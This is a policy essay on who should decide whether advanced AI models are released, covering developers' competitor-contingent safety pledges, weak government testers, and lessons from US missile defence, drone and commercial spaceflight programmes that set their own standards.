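The reasoning behind a clause like OpenAI's is reasonable. Suppose a competitor called Birch releases a similar model that refuses only 900 of 1,000 requests for attack code. Criminals will use Birch's model, so Alder's stricter filter mostly annoys honest programmers. With such a clause, Alder can relax its standard from 990 refusals to, say, 910. Birch can't then use the same clause to go lower, because it would have to stay above Alder. Two companies with this clause therefore can't keep lowering their standards in response to each other.

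But if a third company without such a clause releases a model that refuses 700, Alder and Birch may each drop to just above 700, so the least careful developer determines how low the others can go. If the authorities later force that company to withdraw its model, Alder's and Birch's weaker models will still be on the market, and criminals will use those.

The conditions in OpenAI's clause apply when the company formally lowers its requirements. But in ordinary decisions too, the Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public announcement each time that factor decides the outcome.

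OpenAI would find it hard to confirm rigorously what a competitor has done. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. It gave the example of its September pause, which it said had put it at a competitive disadvantage. An outsider with access to all the developers could tell OpenAI what the others are doing. That would make the clause easier to apply honestly, and perhaps remove much of the need for it.

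In February 2026, Anthropic also made its promise to pause depend on its competitors. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause, even without adequate safeguards, if it lacked a significant lead over them. The reasoning is that if more careful companies stop, less careful ones will take the lead. But the promise no longer applies when the race is close, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

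Anthropic nevertheless voluntarily postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model in November, by at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's behaviour. Amodei does not think the public should have to rely on such decisions. According to InfoCom, he argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

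### Are the government's testers up to it?

Even if developers have the wrong incentives, an outsider could do worse. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is 10 million dollars a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Every developer subject to California's heaviest duties has annual revenue of more than 50 times that amount.

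CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its work may still be good, but people outside the government can't judge it without those reports.

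CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times its budget, which would be roughly 80 million dollars a year, although far fewer of the leading developers are British. CAISI's small size is therefore a political choice and could change quickly. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But money alone would not give it the power to stop a release, which the British institute also lacks.

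Skilled people are scarce too, and they often change jobs. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge between developers and outsiders, but a government with a small budget will usually be outbid for skilled staff.

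Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Earlier tests checked whether the agent had booked the right flight, but finding a serious mistake along the way requires examining every step it took. Developers face the same problem, but they own the records of those steps, while an outside assessor has to ask for them.

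An assessor may also have to rely on the developer's own measurements. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on limits to AI capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It published its models' scores to help establish a common standard. But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that the scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

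Government testers have incentives of their own. An official who approves a model that then causes a disaster may lose her job, while hardly anyone will blame her for holding back a useful model for a year. In the Alder example, suppose the chance of an attack were only 1 in 1,000. The expected damage would be 20 million dollars, against a gain of 300 million. Alder should therefore release the model, but an official worried about blame might still refuse to approve it.

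Politicians can put pressure on an outside evaluator. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would not make up for a loss of trust in the centre's findings.

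Private assessors avoid some of these political problems but depend on the developers' goodwill. Amodei and Sam Altman have promoted independent evaluation firms, yet their companies can limit what those firms see and stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if the largest developers are also setting up or hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a government does not rely on developers for business.

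### Who knows most, and who has the last word?

The developers argue mainly that they understand the model best. A surgeon understands an operation far better than the patient does and can estimate its risks, but the patient decides whether to accept them because it is the patient's body. Alder's engineers may be the best people to estimate that the chance of an attack is 2 per cent, but that expertise doesn't qualify them to judge whether the hospitals and companies that criminals might attack should accept that chance.

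Unlike the patient, the people a release might harm can't each give or refuse consent, so somebody has to decide on their behalf. The debate is mainly about who that should be.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that public agencies or licensed private bodies test the most advanced models, and that the government be allowed to block unsafe ones. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. But he leaves the decision to stop development altogether with the developer. He rejects a general halt because he believes that people can build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

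Democratic congressman Greg Casar does not want to wait for Anthropic to change its mind. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). With this ban, Congress would make the most important decision once, for all developers. Someone would still have to judge which models were too powerful, and the developers would hold most of the evidence.

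Thayer prefers an agreement that the industry helps to write, and argues that the White House Accord beats years of rulemaking by agencies that move far more slowly than AI does. He is right about the speed, since six companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. But they could agree so quickly partly because the Accord left each of them in charge of its own releases. As a first step, it may well be better than having nothing in place for several years, though it doesn't settle who decides when an auditor and a chief executive disagree.

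OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but they don't say how to enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Amodei has answered those questions, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

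Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence need a public explanation. That requirement would apply whether the developer or an outsider decides. By that standard, OpenAI did better than the US government, because it published at least some of its reasons for releasing Astra, while the government has published nothing about its review of the same model.

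The scores in Schuett and colleagues' survey make more sense when the two questions are separated. The experts could want outsiders to verify the thresholds without wanting governments to set them alone, because a government acting alone would lack much of what the developer knows. An outsider with the final say need not know as much as Alder's engineers, but it must know enough to tell a sound estimate of 2 per cent from an optimistic one. Otherwise it must either believe Alder every time or stop releases on suspicion.

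## What happened when US missile defence was built without fixed requirements?

An outsider can also know a great deal about a system without having the power to stop it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has been in this position with US missile defence for more than two decades. In 2002 the Department of Defense allowed its new Missile Defense Agency (MDA) to set its own goals, change them, and decide for itself when a weapon was ready to deploy. Congress asked GAO to report on the agency's progress every year. GAO had published 60 reports on the subject by October 2020, according to its *Missile Defense* (2020), so the case is unusually well documented.

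Under capability-based acquisition, the agency deploys whatever a programme can deliver by a certain date and improves it later. This resembles a staged AI release in which each stage brings a more capable model.

Much of the trouble was in the part of the system that protects the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. Satellites detect a launch, and radars pick out the warhead from the spent motors and decoys around it. An interceptor then carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where it steers itself into the warhead at a combined speed of about 10 kilometres per second. The kill vehicle destroys the warhead by colliding with it, so it must hit it directly.

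### How the Pentagon normally buys a weapon

Military commanders normally write down what a major weapon must be able to do. Congress pays for research and production from separate funds and expects a request for production money to cover the full cost of each item. A senior official outside the programme reviews it at set points and decides whether it may continue.

These reviews depend on a baseline, a document that states what the weapon will cost, when it will be ready and how well it will perform. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2011) explains that a higher-level official must approve the baseline before full engineering work begins, and that managers need approval to change it. The programme must also obtain an independent cost estimate, send Congress regular reports and disclose certain increases in unit cost. It must complete operational testing before it moves beyond limited production.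 The Pentagon's independent director of testing then assesses whether the weapon is fit for combat.

A baseline can change, so it is less rigid than a law requiring 990 refusals from Alder's model. But the people building the weapon can't change it on their own, whereas an AI developer can change its own published framework without anyone else's approval.

### What the agency did not have to do

Most of these duties begin when a programme formally enters the engineering phase. The Pentagon avoided them by never moving missile defence into that phase, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007). It treated the whole system as research until MDA could hand a finished weapon to a military service. Until then, MDA did not need an independent cost estimate or an operational test before deployment, and it could use research money to build interceptors for active service.

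POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, a critical article from a watchdog group, reported that a directive from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had also eliminated the documents in which commanders set their requirements. The group complained that the independent director of testing lacked full access to MDA's test documents.

In February 2002 a senior Pentagon official gave MDA's director the authority to set and change the baseline. The director also managed the programme and decided when each part could advance, so the same person set the standard and judged whether the agency had met it. He had to keep his superiors and Congress informed, but he could make most decisions without their approval.

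A serious argument for this freedom was that fixed requirements depend on planners knowing what a weapon will face. GAO counted at least 25 countries that had sophisticated missile technology or were acquiring it, and nobody could say which missile, carrying which decoys, an interceptor would have to hit ten years later. Commanders who wrote an exact specification in 2002 might have ended up with a defence against the wrong threat.

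The other reason was haste. Later in 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the agency to begin deploying a defence in 2004. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reports that MDA had until then concentrated on a test bed, where engineers could try out and improve their designs. MDA had therefore received much of its freedom as an experimental programme, and kept it when its job changed to putting weapons into service.

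### Block 2004

MDA organised its work in two-year "blocks". For each block, it set goals for how much equipment it would deploy and for that equipment's cost and performance.

The first block, Block 2004, ended in December 2005. MDA had deployed a working system of radars, ships and interceptors faster than it had planned, but it fell short of its 2003 goals by 10 long-range interceptors, six Aegis ships, 11 missiles for those ships and two radars. GAO put the cost at about 7.7 billion dollars, a billion over the goal. Most of the extra money went on keeping the deployed equipment running, and the overrun would have been larger if MDA had not postponed some work to the next block.

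GAO also could not establish how well the defence would perform. MDA had not yet completed a successful start-to-finish test of the long-range system using interceptors like those it had deployed. MDA's auditors found that the interceptor's design requirements were unclear and sometimes incomplete, and that its reliability was uncertain.

MDA had planned eight steps for the long-range system, including a full test of the design, before deciding whether to produce and deploy the system. To meet the president's deadline, it carried out several of the steps at once. It kept to a more careful sequence for systems it was not yet deploying, such as a laser mounted on an aircraft, so the deadline evidently led it to abandon a method it knew how to follow.

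### Why a moving baseline defeats an auditor

An auditor measures a programme's progress by comparing what it delivered with what it promised, which is difficult when the programme can change its promises. Between 2003 and the middle of 2005, MDA lowered its delivery goals for the block three times. In 2006 GAO compared MDA's interceptors with the 2003 goals and found it 10 short. A year later, GAO used a later goal and reported that MDA had deployed 10 of 18, a shortfall of eight. The original goal must therefore have been 20.

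The next block, for 2006 and 2007, shows how the same thing can happen with money.

| Block 2006 | Goal in March 2005 | Goal in March 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range interceptors | Up to 15 | Up to 12 |
| Aegis missiles | 19 | 15 |
| Destroyers upgraded to shoot down missiles | 8 | 7 |
| Command and control suites | 3 | Deferred |
| Cost, as MDA stated it | $20.458 billion | $20.340 billion |
| Cost, without future work on THAAD | $19.324 billion | $20.340 billion |

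By MDA's figures, the cost goal fell by $118 million. But the agency had moved $1.134 billion of future work on THAAD, a shorter-range defence, into the following block. GAO calculated that without this transfer, the goal would have risen by about $1 billion while the amount of equipment fell.

MDA had a reasonable explanation for the transfer, since it would not deliver THAAD during Block 2006 and GAO itself recommended that a block include only equipment due in that period. A transfer like this can make the accounts more sensible and still hide an increase from anyone who compares the two totals.

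Postponed work caused a similar problem. When costs rose, MDA postponed some tasks to the next block and counted their cost there, which made the first block look cheaper than it was and the second more expensive. Officials could not tell GAO how much of the Block 2006 budget went to tasks left over from Block 2004. GAO also could not compare the planned and actual cost of a single long-range interceptor, because MDA had spread the money over several budgets.

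GAO wrote that MDA had managed the programme within the powers it had been given. The agency had about $10 billion a year and could not legally overspend, so when one task cost more than expected, it had to cut or delay another. A programme with a fixed baseline would face the same choice, but its managers would have to explain the change to someone who could refuse it.

MDA responded to GAO's criticism at the end of 2007 by announcing new blocks based on particular threats and promising to stop moving work between blocks. In June 2009, before it had finished introducing the new blocks, it abandoned them and began to manage missile defence as a single programme. Each reorganisation made it harder to connect the new plans with the old. GAO concluded that the lack of baselines, together with uncertain requirements and costs, had put missile defence on "a path to an undefined destination at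 an unknown cost".

MDA also made progress. In 2010, after Congress had passed laws requiring baselines, it gave Congress baselines for several of its systems and began to review some decisions jointly with the military services. Yet in February 2022 GAO found that the agency was still adjusting its baselines in ways that outsiders could not clearly trace, and was not regularly comparing them with the originals. Auditors can use an original baseline to check what has changed since, and Alder should keep its first model for the same reason.

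### Building interceptors before testing them

MDA met its deadline through concurrency, which means producing or deploying a system before its development is finished. The first deployment consisted of five interceptors and their control equipment, according to a GAO passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The agency kept producing interceptors while it tested the design.

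One result, GAO had reported in 2007, was that poor quality control might have let unreliable or unsuitable parts into the interceptors. MDA planned to use better parts from the eighteenth interceptor onwards and, two years later, to begin replacing the parts in the first 17, at a cost of at least 65.5 million dollars.

A newer version of the interceptor caused a more expensive problem. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), from the specialist blog Mostly Missile Defense, points out that MDA had deployed interceptors before a successful intercept test. The agency was already producing the new version when it discovered a design fault. The cost of confirming by flight test that the new version worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012). MDA also risked having to repair interceptors it had already deployed.

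GAO objected to committing to production before engineers had finished developing a weapon, though it accepted that some overlap between development and production is understandable. Overlap also makes later decisions worse, because managers want to keep the production line busy and a failed test comes when stopping is most expensive. Even so, failed flight tests in the 2011 financial year forced MDA to slow or suspend production of three of the four kinds of interceptor it was making.

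In September 2006 the long-range interceptor destroyed a target representative of a real threat, its first successful interception since 2002. The result exceeded the test's goals, but the test covered only one way of using the system. One fault had appeared in every flight test since 1999, and engineers had not found the cause, although it had not prevented any test from achieving its main aim. In March 2019 MDA launched two interceptors at one long-range target for the first time and hit it, as Defense Daily's *GAO Details RKV Issues Add $600 Million In Cost* reported.

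These successes show that the system can work under test conditions, but not how often it would work in a war. Even ten hits in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. By 2020 the Pentagon's director of testing had been reporting for more than a decade that he could not quantify the system's effectiveness, because MDA had not done enough flight and ground tests.

### The cancelled kill vehicle

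MDA announced in March 2014 that it would build a Redesigned Kill Vehicle, which would perform better and be easier to produce, test and maintain. The agency planned to deploy the new vehicle by 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *National Missile Defense Set Back*. Boeing was the main contractor, but MDA kept authority over the design and combined ideas from several companies.

Early on, the Pentagon's cost assessment office advised MDA to develop alternative designs for some components until it had confirmed that the main design worked. MDA declined because this would lengthen development and probably delay the first deliveries. Two military commands that would rely on the weapon also doubted whether its sensor could detect and track threats under the conditions of a long-range missile attack. In May 2017 GAO recommended a comprehensive review of the programme, but the Department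 of Defense did not carry it out. Instead, MDA adopted a plan that year to accelerate the programme.

The department stopped work in May 2019 and cancelled the contract in August. *Pentagon Seeks New Missile Interceptor* (Reif, 2019) quotes the official reason as "technical design problems". *The Pentagon Canceled a Boeing Contract to Develop a Better Missile Defense* (Burns, 2019) reports that officials considered the problems either insurmountable or too costly to correct. By then MDA had spent 1.21 billion dollars, 340 million more than its original estimate for the whole development, including the first eight vehicles. Defense News (2020) reported that the estimated cost of development had more than tripled and the schedule had slipped by four years.

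MDA disputed part of this account. It told GAO that senior officials had approved its strategy, that it had monitored the technical risks throughout, and that it had continued until it was clear the contractor could not overcome them. GAO replied that MDA had selected components with known performance risks.

The cancellation also counts in the Pentagon's favour, because it kept a flawed design out of service. That is what a stage gate is supposed to do, though here it took several years and more than a billion dollars. Outside expertise was available, since the cost office, the military commands and GAO had all foreseen problems, but none of them could make MDA pause.

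### What the freedom achieved

Supporters of MDA's approach can fairly say that it produced a defence. The agency met demanding deadlines and had deployed 44 long-range interceptors by 2020. GAO acknowledged in 2007 that the first deployment might not have been possible without MDA's unusual freedom. An uncertain defence was also arguably better than none, which was the alternative in 2004.

MDA could still correct mistakes while setting its own rules. The agency sent its quality staff to examine a troubled supplier, which then hired specialists and reorganised its processes. Between March 2004 and September 2005, test failures there fell by 43 per cent.

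Some programmes did much better than the long-range interceptor. In the 2019 financial year, the ship-based Aegis system hit its targets in all five intercept tests, two against ballistic missiles and three against cruise missiles. MDA also received 50 SM-3 Block IB missiles, one type of Aegis missile, instead of the planned 36, although some of the 50 had been due the previous year.

According to GAO, officials responded to one of its recommendations by postponing the decision on full production of this missile in 2015, so that they could change the design and test further. After more failed tests, they did not begin full production until 2018, though they kept ordering smaller batches each year. They also held back a newer version, the Block IIA. When a valve did not respond properly during an otherwise successful test in December 2018, Pentagon officials advised against starting production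 until engineers had solved the problem. MDA got approval ten months later.

Aegis therefore suggests that an agency can develop weapons in steps, without a complete requirement at the start, if it is willing to hold back production after a bad test. By 2011, Aegis was the only deployed part of the system that independent testers had been able to assess for fitness in combat, and that assessment had limitations. Its record is only loosely comparable to the long-range interceptor's, because hitting a shorter-range missile is a different engineering problem. But the results fit the view that deadlines and hurried production damaged the long-range interceptor more than the lack of an exact specification did.

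### What changed in 2020

In August 2020 the deputy defence secretary, David Norquist, approved a memorandum on governing missile defence, Inside Defense reported. Its most important change was that an under secretary of defence, rather than the director of the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), now decides whether a major MDA programme may move to its next phase.

In *Missile Defense* (2021), GAO welcomed this and other changes it had recommended. MDA must obtain independent cost estimates and get the under secretary's approval for its acquisition strategies. The people who will use the weapons have more say in the requirements. The new process also calls for independent assessments of technical risk.

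An assessment alone may not change much, as two later interceptors show. *Missile Defense* (GAO, 2022) reports that MDA did not at first plan to get an independent risk assessment or cost estimate for an interceptor for hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at very high speed. After GAO objected, experts elsewhere in the Pentagon assessed the risks, and GAO later recorded that MDA had revised its plans and schedule to address many of their concerns. A similar review found several serious risks in the Next Generation Interceptor, the successor to the cancelled kill vehicle project, but MDA disagreed with key parts of the review. GAO (2024) reported that the agency had taken only limited steps in response.

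GAO's remaining complaint is about requirements. Commanders now approve broad priorities, but at the time of the reforms MDA still wrote the detailed requirements for each weapon itself. GAO worried that MDA might discover late in development that a design didn't meet users' needs, when changing it would be slow and expensive. It recommended that users provide detailed requirements early, and that MDA compare alternative weapons against requirements users had approved.

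The Pentagon has since fixed part of the problem. Its joint requirements council, which represents the users, approved a first list of missile defence priorities in March 2023. But a revised charter for MDA, issued in April 2025, did not require the comparison of alternatives. In June 2026 an MDA official told GAO that new internal instructions, which might include this requirement, were nearly ready.

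The other gap is still open. A Space Command official told GAO that month that the Pentagon had suspended work on new rules for involving users when it made major announcements about Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan for a larger missile defence of the United States, and about a wider reform of how it buys weapons. Officials were considering whether to resume the work. The Pentagon has therefore committed to an ambitious new defence without settling how its future operators will set the detailed requirements.

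It is hard to say how much the 2020 reforms have improved results. In 2020, MDA delivered 82 of 132 planned interceptors and carried out two of nine planned flight tests (Adamczyk, 2021, *GAO report*), but the reforms were too recent to have affected those figures. In 2023, with total spending above $194 billion, GAO noted again that MDA had not been meeting its own annual goals.

### How much of this applies to an AI company

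GAO mostly studied whether MDA delivered working equipment on time and at the expected price. The missile defence case is weak evidence on whether developers will release dangerous models, because an AI model that fails can harm people who would otherwise have been safe, while an interceptor that misses leaves people as exposed as they would have been without it. Cost overruns also matter less to the public when a private company is spending its own money.

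Software is also easier to repair. MDA had to take interceptors out of service to replace their parts, while Alder can correct a model on its own servers within days. It is therefore often sensible to release hosted software unfinished and improve it later, but much less sensible to do this with published weights.

Alder can also test far more cheaply than MDA, which spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a few flight tests. Alder can send its model 1,000 requests in an afternoon, so it has much less excuse for releasing first and testing later, at least for problems that such tests can reveal.

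The moving baseline applies to AI in almost the same way. Suppose Alder promises in January that its next model will refuse 990 of 1,000 requests for attack code and that it will test for five kinds of misuse. In June the model refuses only 970, and two of the tests are behind schedule. Alder lowers its goal to 960, postpones the two tests until the next release, and announces that the model has met every goal. Alder may have a good reason for each change, and California's SB 53 would allow the changes if Alder disclosed and explained them. But a customer who reads only the June framework will not know that the January one would have stopped the release.

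GAO could uncover such changes because MDA had to report its goals to Congress, and GAO's auditors had the right to examine the agency's records each year. No outside body has comparable access to every leading AI developer. An auditor with that access could at least compare a developer's model in June with what the developer promised in January.

GAO's access had limited effect, however. In 2003 it was already warning about the risks of the president's deadline, but until 2020 MDA's director kept the power to move programmes forward. An AI company can release several generations of models in a year, so an auditor who has to persuade the company each time will usually be arguing about a model that people are already using.

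## How have other programmes fared when developers set their own standards?

The Missile Defense Agency's freedom to set its own goals may not have caused most of its trouble, because it also had a presidential deadline and an exceptionally hard engineering problem. Other developers have had similar freedom with very different amounts of outside checking. The US military developed two drones, Global Hawk and Predator, with few fixed requirements but many auditors. American companies that fly people into space need a government licence, but no federal safety rules protect the people on board. OceanGate, the company behind the Titan submersible, took passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a hull that nobody had certified.

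### A drone with one fixed requirement

In 1994 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, began work on two spy drones that could stay at high altitude for long periods, the conventional Global Hawk and the stealthier DarkStar. Earlier American drones had tended to cost too much, arrive late and disappoint their users. *Innovative Acquisition Approaches* (Drezner, Sommer and Leonard, 1999) describes how DARPA tried to avoid these problems. It could waive almost all the usual purchasing rules, and it gave the contractors only one firm requirement, a price of $10 million each for the eleventh to twentieth aircraft of each type. The contractors could sacrifice any performance goal to meet that price.

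The price was a fixed external requirement, but officials had based it on what the Air Force might be willing to pay, without seriously analysing what such an aircraft would cost.

The plan assumed that the contractor would drop or downgrade any feature that proved too expensive, but this rarely happened. Teledyne Ryan, which won the Global Hawk contract, began by turning all the performance goals into requirements, which it could relax later if necessary to keep the price down. Because officials had never settled what the drone had to do to be useful in a war, neither they nor the company could tell which features were dispensable, and they kept nearly all of them.

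By December 1998 the Pentagon expected a Global Hawk to cost $14.8 million and a DarkStar $13.7 million, both above the required price of $10 million, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1998). Even these estimates were probably too low, because the programme's definition of price left out several costs that the Pentagon normally counts. The Pentagon cancelled DarkStar the next month and eventually abandoned the price requirement.

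DARPA kept its own staff small and expected competition to discipline the contractors. Then budget cuts forced it to choose a single company for the Global Hawk development phase, which removed that discipline before anyone had built an aircraft. Drezner and colleagues found that the looser rules made design and development cheaper, partly by eliminating layers of review. But the rules also led to poor engineering discipline. The contractors wrote specifications while already building the systems, and gave too little attention to making the parts work together.

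Two accidents followed. In March 1999 an air base preparing for an exercise tested a radio command that ends a drone's flight. A Global Hawk in the air received and executed the command, and the crash destroyed the programme's only set of optical and infrared sensors along with the aircraft. Investigators and participants disagreed about whether Teledyne Ryan had properly notified the authorities of the flight. That December another Global Hawk landed safely, then followed a faulty instruction to taxi at 155 knots (about 290 kilometres per hour) and ran off the runway, causing $5.3 million of damage.

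Until then the contractor had directed the flight tests. After the second accident, the commander of Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the drones flew, refused to let testing continue under the contractor's direction. The Air Force's own test centre took over in February 2000. The commander had not written any requirement for Global Hawk, but he controlled the base where it had to fly, so he could stop further tests until someone other than the contractor was in charge of safety.

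Global Hawk completed its demonstration that summer. It made 21 flights in support of military exercises over 12 months, and the official assessment recommended putting it into service quickly. The Air Force soon sent demonstration aircraft to Afghanistan. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *5 May 2003*, a single Global Hawk flew 5 per cent of the surveillance missions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq but gathered more than 55 per cent of the data on targets that had to be attacked quickly. The foundation may have picked a flattering statistic, but GAO, which is usually critical of weapons programmes, also judged that the demonstrators had supported combat very effectively.

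The freedom therefore produced a useful aircraft, but not one that was ready for production. The government spent $963 million on the demonstration, against an estimate of $512 million, and got seven Global Hawks instead of the planned ten. To save money, DARPA also turned down some structural testing, so nobody knew how long the airframe would last. Congress insisted on another engineering phase before full production.

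### The larger Global Hawk

In March 2001 the Pentagon approved a cautious plan for the Air Force to buy 63 aircraft much like the ones that had already flown, and add better sensors as engineers proved them. A year later it dropped this plan in favour of a larger aircraft, Global Hawk B, which could carry 50% more weight. To get it sooner, the Air Force decided to develop the sensors and design, test and produce the aircraft at the same time. Similar concurrency had hurt missile defence. The Air Force planned to buy almost half of the larger aircraft before a production model had completed its flight tests.

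GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) reports that managers had expected the new design to be very similar to the old one, but within a year of starting production they had authorised more than 2,000 changes to a set of 1,400 drawings. The company building the tail scrapped seven of its first eight main structural parts. By January 2006 the Air Force was planning to buy 51 aircraft instead of 63, and the average cost per aircraft, including its share of development and ground equipment, had risen 73 per cent, from $75.6 million to $130.5 million. Part of that increase paid for a more capable aircraft. Neither figure can be compared directly with the old $10 million price, which covered only the aircraft itself.

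One outside check was a US law known as Nunn-McCurdy, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when a weapon's unit cost rises past certain limits, and to certify the programme to Congress if the rise is large enough. In April 2005 the Air Force reported that the purchase cost of each aircraft had risen 18 per cent. GAO found that the Air Force had left out $401 million and that the cost had actually risen 31 per cent. The law relied on the Air Force's own accounts, so an auditor was needed to check them.

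GAO had less success changing the plan. In 2004 and 2006, it recommended that the Air Force limit production until tests showed that the design worked. The Pentagon disagreed both times, and in 2006 it argued that a limit would itself cause significant costs and delays.

### Fixed requirements arrive

In 2007 the Pentagon restructured the Global Hawk programme around a fixed list of requirements for each version, many with dates. If a lack of firm requirements had been the main problem, the programme should then have begun to recover.

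In *Global Hawk*, Fox, Kodzwa and colleagues (2011) investigated why the purchase cost of each aircraft was on course to rise another 23 per cent from the 2007 plan. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit centre that does research for the Pentagon. About a fifth of the growth they examined came from work that the new requirements called for but the cost estimate had left out, such as rebuilding the communications and ground stations. The schedule had also been impossible from the start. Fox and colleagues called such flaws "birth defects", because officials could have known about them when they approved the plan. They also blamed poor performance by the government and its contractors, and a lack of accountability among the officials in charge.

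This is evidence that a fixed requirement is not enough. The Pentagon specified exactly what it wanted but did not establish that the programme could deliver it within the budget and schedule. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by requiring 990 refusals from Alder without finding out whether anyone knows how to build a filter that can achieve that.

The requirements did give testers something to test against. One required a group of aircraft, flying almost continuously, to provide 55 per cent of the coverage wanted over 30 days. In trials between October 2010 and January 2011, the Block 30 version provided 27 per cent. *Global Hawk*, a report by the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E), concluded that Block 30 was not effective for near-continuous surveillance. The aircraft broke down too often, and their sensor for intercepting signals did not consistently produce usable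 intelligence.

The Air Force nevertheless sent Block 30 aircraft to three regions in early 2011. In August it declared them operational for taking images. That month it also stopped a further round of testing because of a serious fault in the aircraft's control software. Engineers had noticed the fault earlier but underestimated it.

The decision to deploy had some justification. The images met or exceeded most of the requirements, and a quarter of the coverage a commander wanted is better than none. The Air Force also began buying more spare parts and fixing the least reliable components, and DOT&E expected coverage to reach about 45 per cent. But for deployment, the 55 per cent requirement was only a goal, because the organisation that had missed it could decide to go ahead.

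### Why Predator did better

Predator is a useful comparison because it also began as a demonstration in 1994, and its second version also had few formal requirements. The first demonstrator arrived six months after the contract. In 1997 the Pentagon approved the aircraft for production without a normal development phase, and the Air Force then had to set up a team to deal with poor reliability. By early 2006 the manufacturer had delivered 129 Predators of the first version.

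The second version, Predator B, was larger and carried more weapons. When the Pentagon approved its development in February 2004, the programme had neither a formal requirements document nor a comparison with alternative weapons. The Air Force said the war on terrorism had left no time for either. Officials at first planned to develop and produce the aircraft in much the same hurried way as Global Hawk B.

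A group of senior Air Force executives called Task Force Arnold prevented this. Based on its assessment, the Secretary of the Air Force ordered the programme to proceed in increments. The first Predator Bs would enter service as an interim force, production would take five years longer, and full initial service would come three years later than planned. The task force also examined commanders' requests for extra features and decided which the programme could afford. Predator B also had the advantage that its contractor had already built and flown two prototypes.

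GAO found that by January 2006 the average cost of a Predator B had grown by 11 per cent and the planned number of aircraft had not changed.

| | Global Hawk | Predator B |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2001 to January 2006 | February 2004 to January 2006 |
| Planned aircraft | 63, cut to 51 | 63, unchanged |
| Development cost | Up 166 per cent | Up 16 per cent |
| Total cost per aircraft | Up 73 per cent | Up 11 per cent |

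The comparison is somewhat biased in Predator's favour. Predator's figures cover less than two years, against almost five for Global Hawk, and costs often rise later in a programme. The Air Force also planned to buy 21 Predator Bs before finishing operational tests, and expected to have to modify about ten of them. GAO also judged both programmes against the incremental method it had recommended for years. Even so, the gap between the programmes is large, and a more complete set of requirements cannot explain it. Predator's managers took a smaller technical step, and someone senior to them was willing to accept a delay.

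### Passengers in space

A developer who misjudges a drone mostly wastes money, because nobody is on board. Private spaceflight carries people, and the United States treats their safety separately from the public's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches to protect the public, but Congress has barred it from proposing safety rules for the people on board, except in specified circumstances. Instead, companies must get customers' informed consent after telling them that the flight is risky and that the government has not certified the vehicle.

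Congress calls this a learning period. It introduced the period in December 2004 to avoid stifling a new industry, according to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space. The argument resembles the one for leaving AI developers alone. In 2004 companies had hardly any experience of carrying passengers, and a rule based on one type of spacecraft might have prevented other companies from inventing a safer one.

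The learning period was supposed to end in 2012. SpaceNews reported that Congress extended it because too few people had flown to provide a basis for rules. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. A law passed the following year extended the period to October 2023. Further extensions moved the date to May 2024 and then January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the period is now due to end on 1 January 2028, more than 23 years after it began.

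The 2015 law also asked for an independent view of whether the industry was ready for rules. In 2023, the research organisation RAND found that companies had made some progress on voluntary safety standards but that much work remained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. RAND recommended that Congress let the learning period expire and give the FAA enough resources to do its new job, but Congress extended the period.

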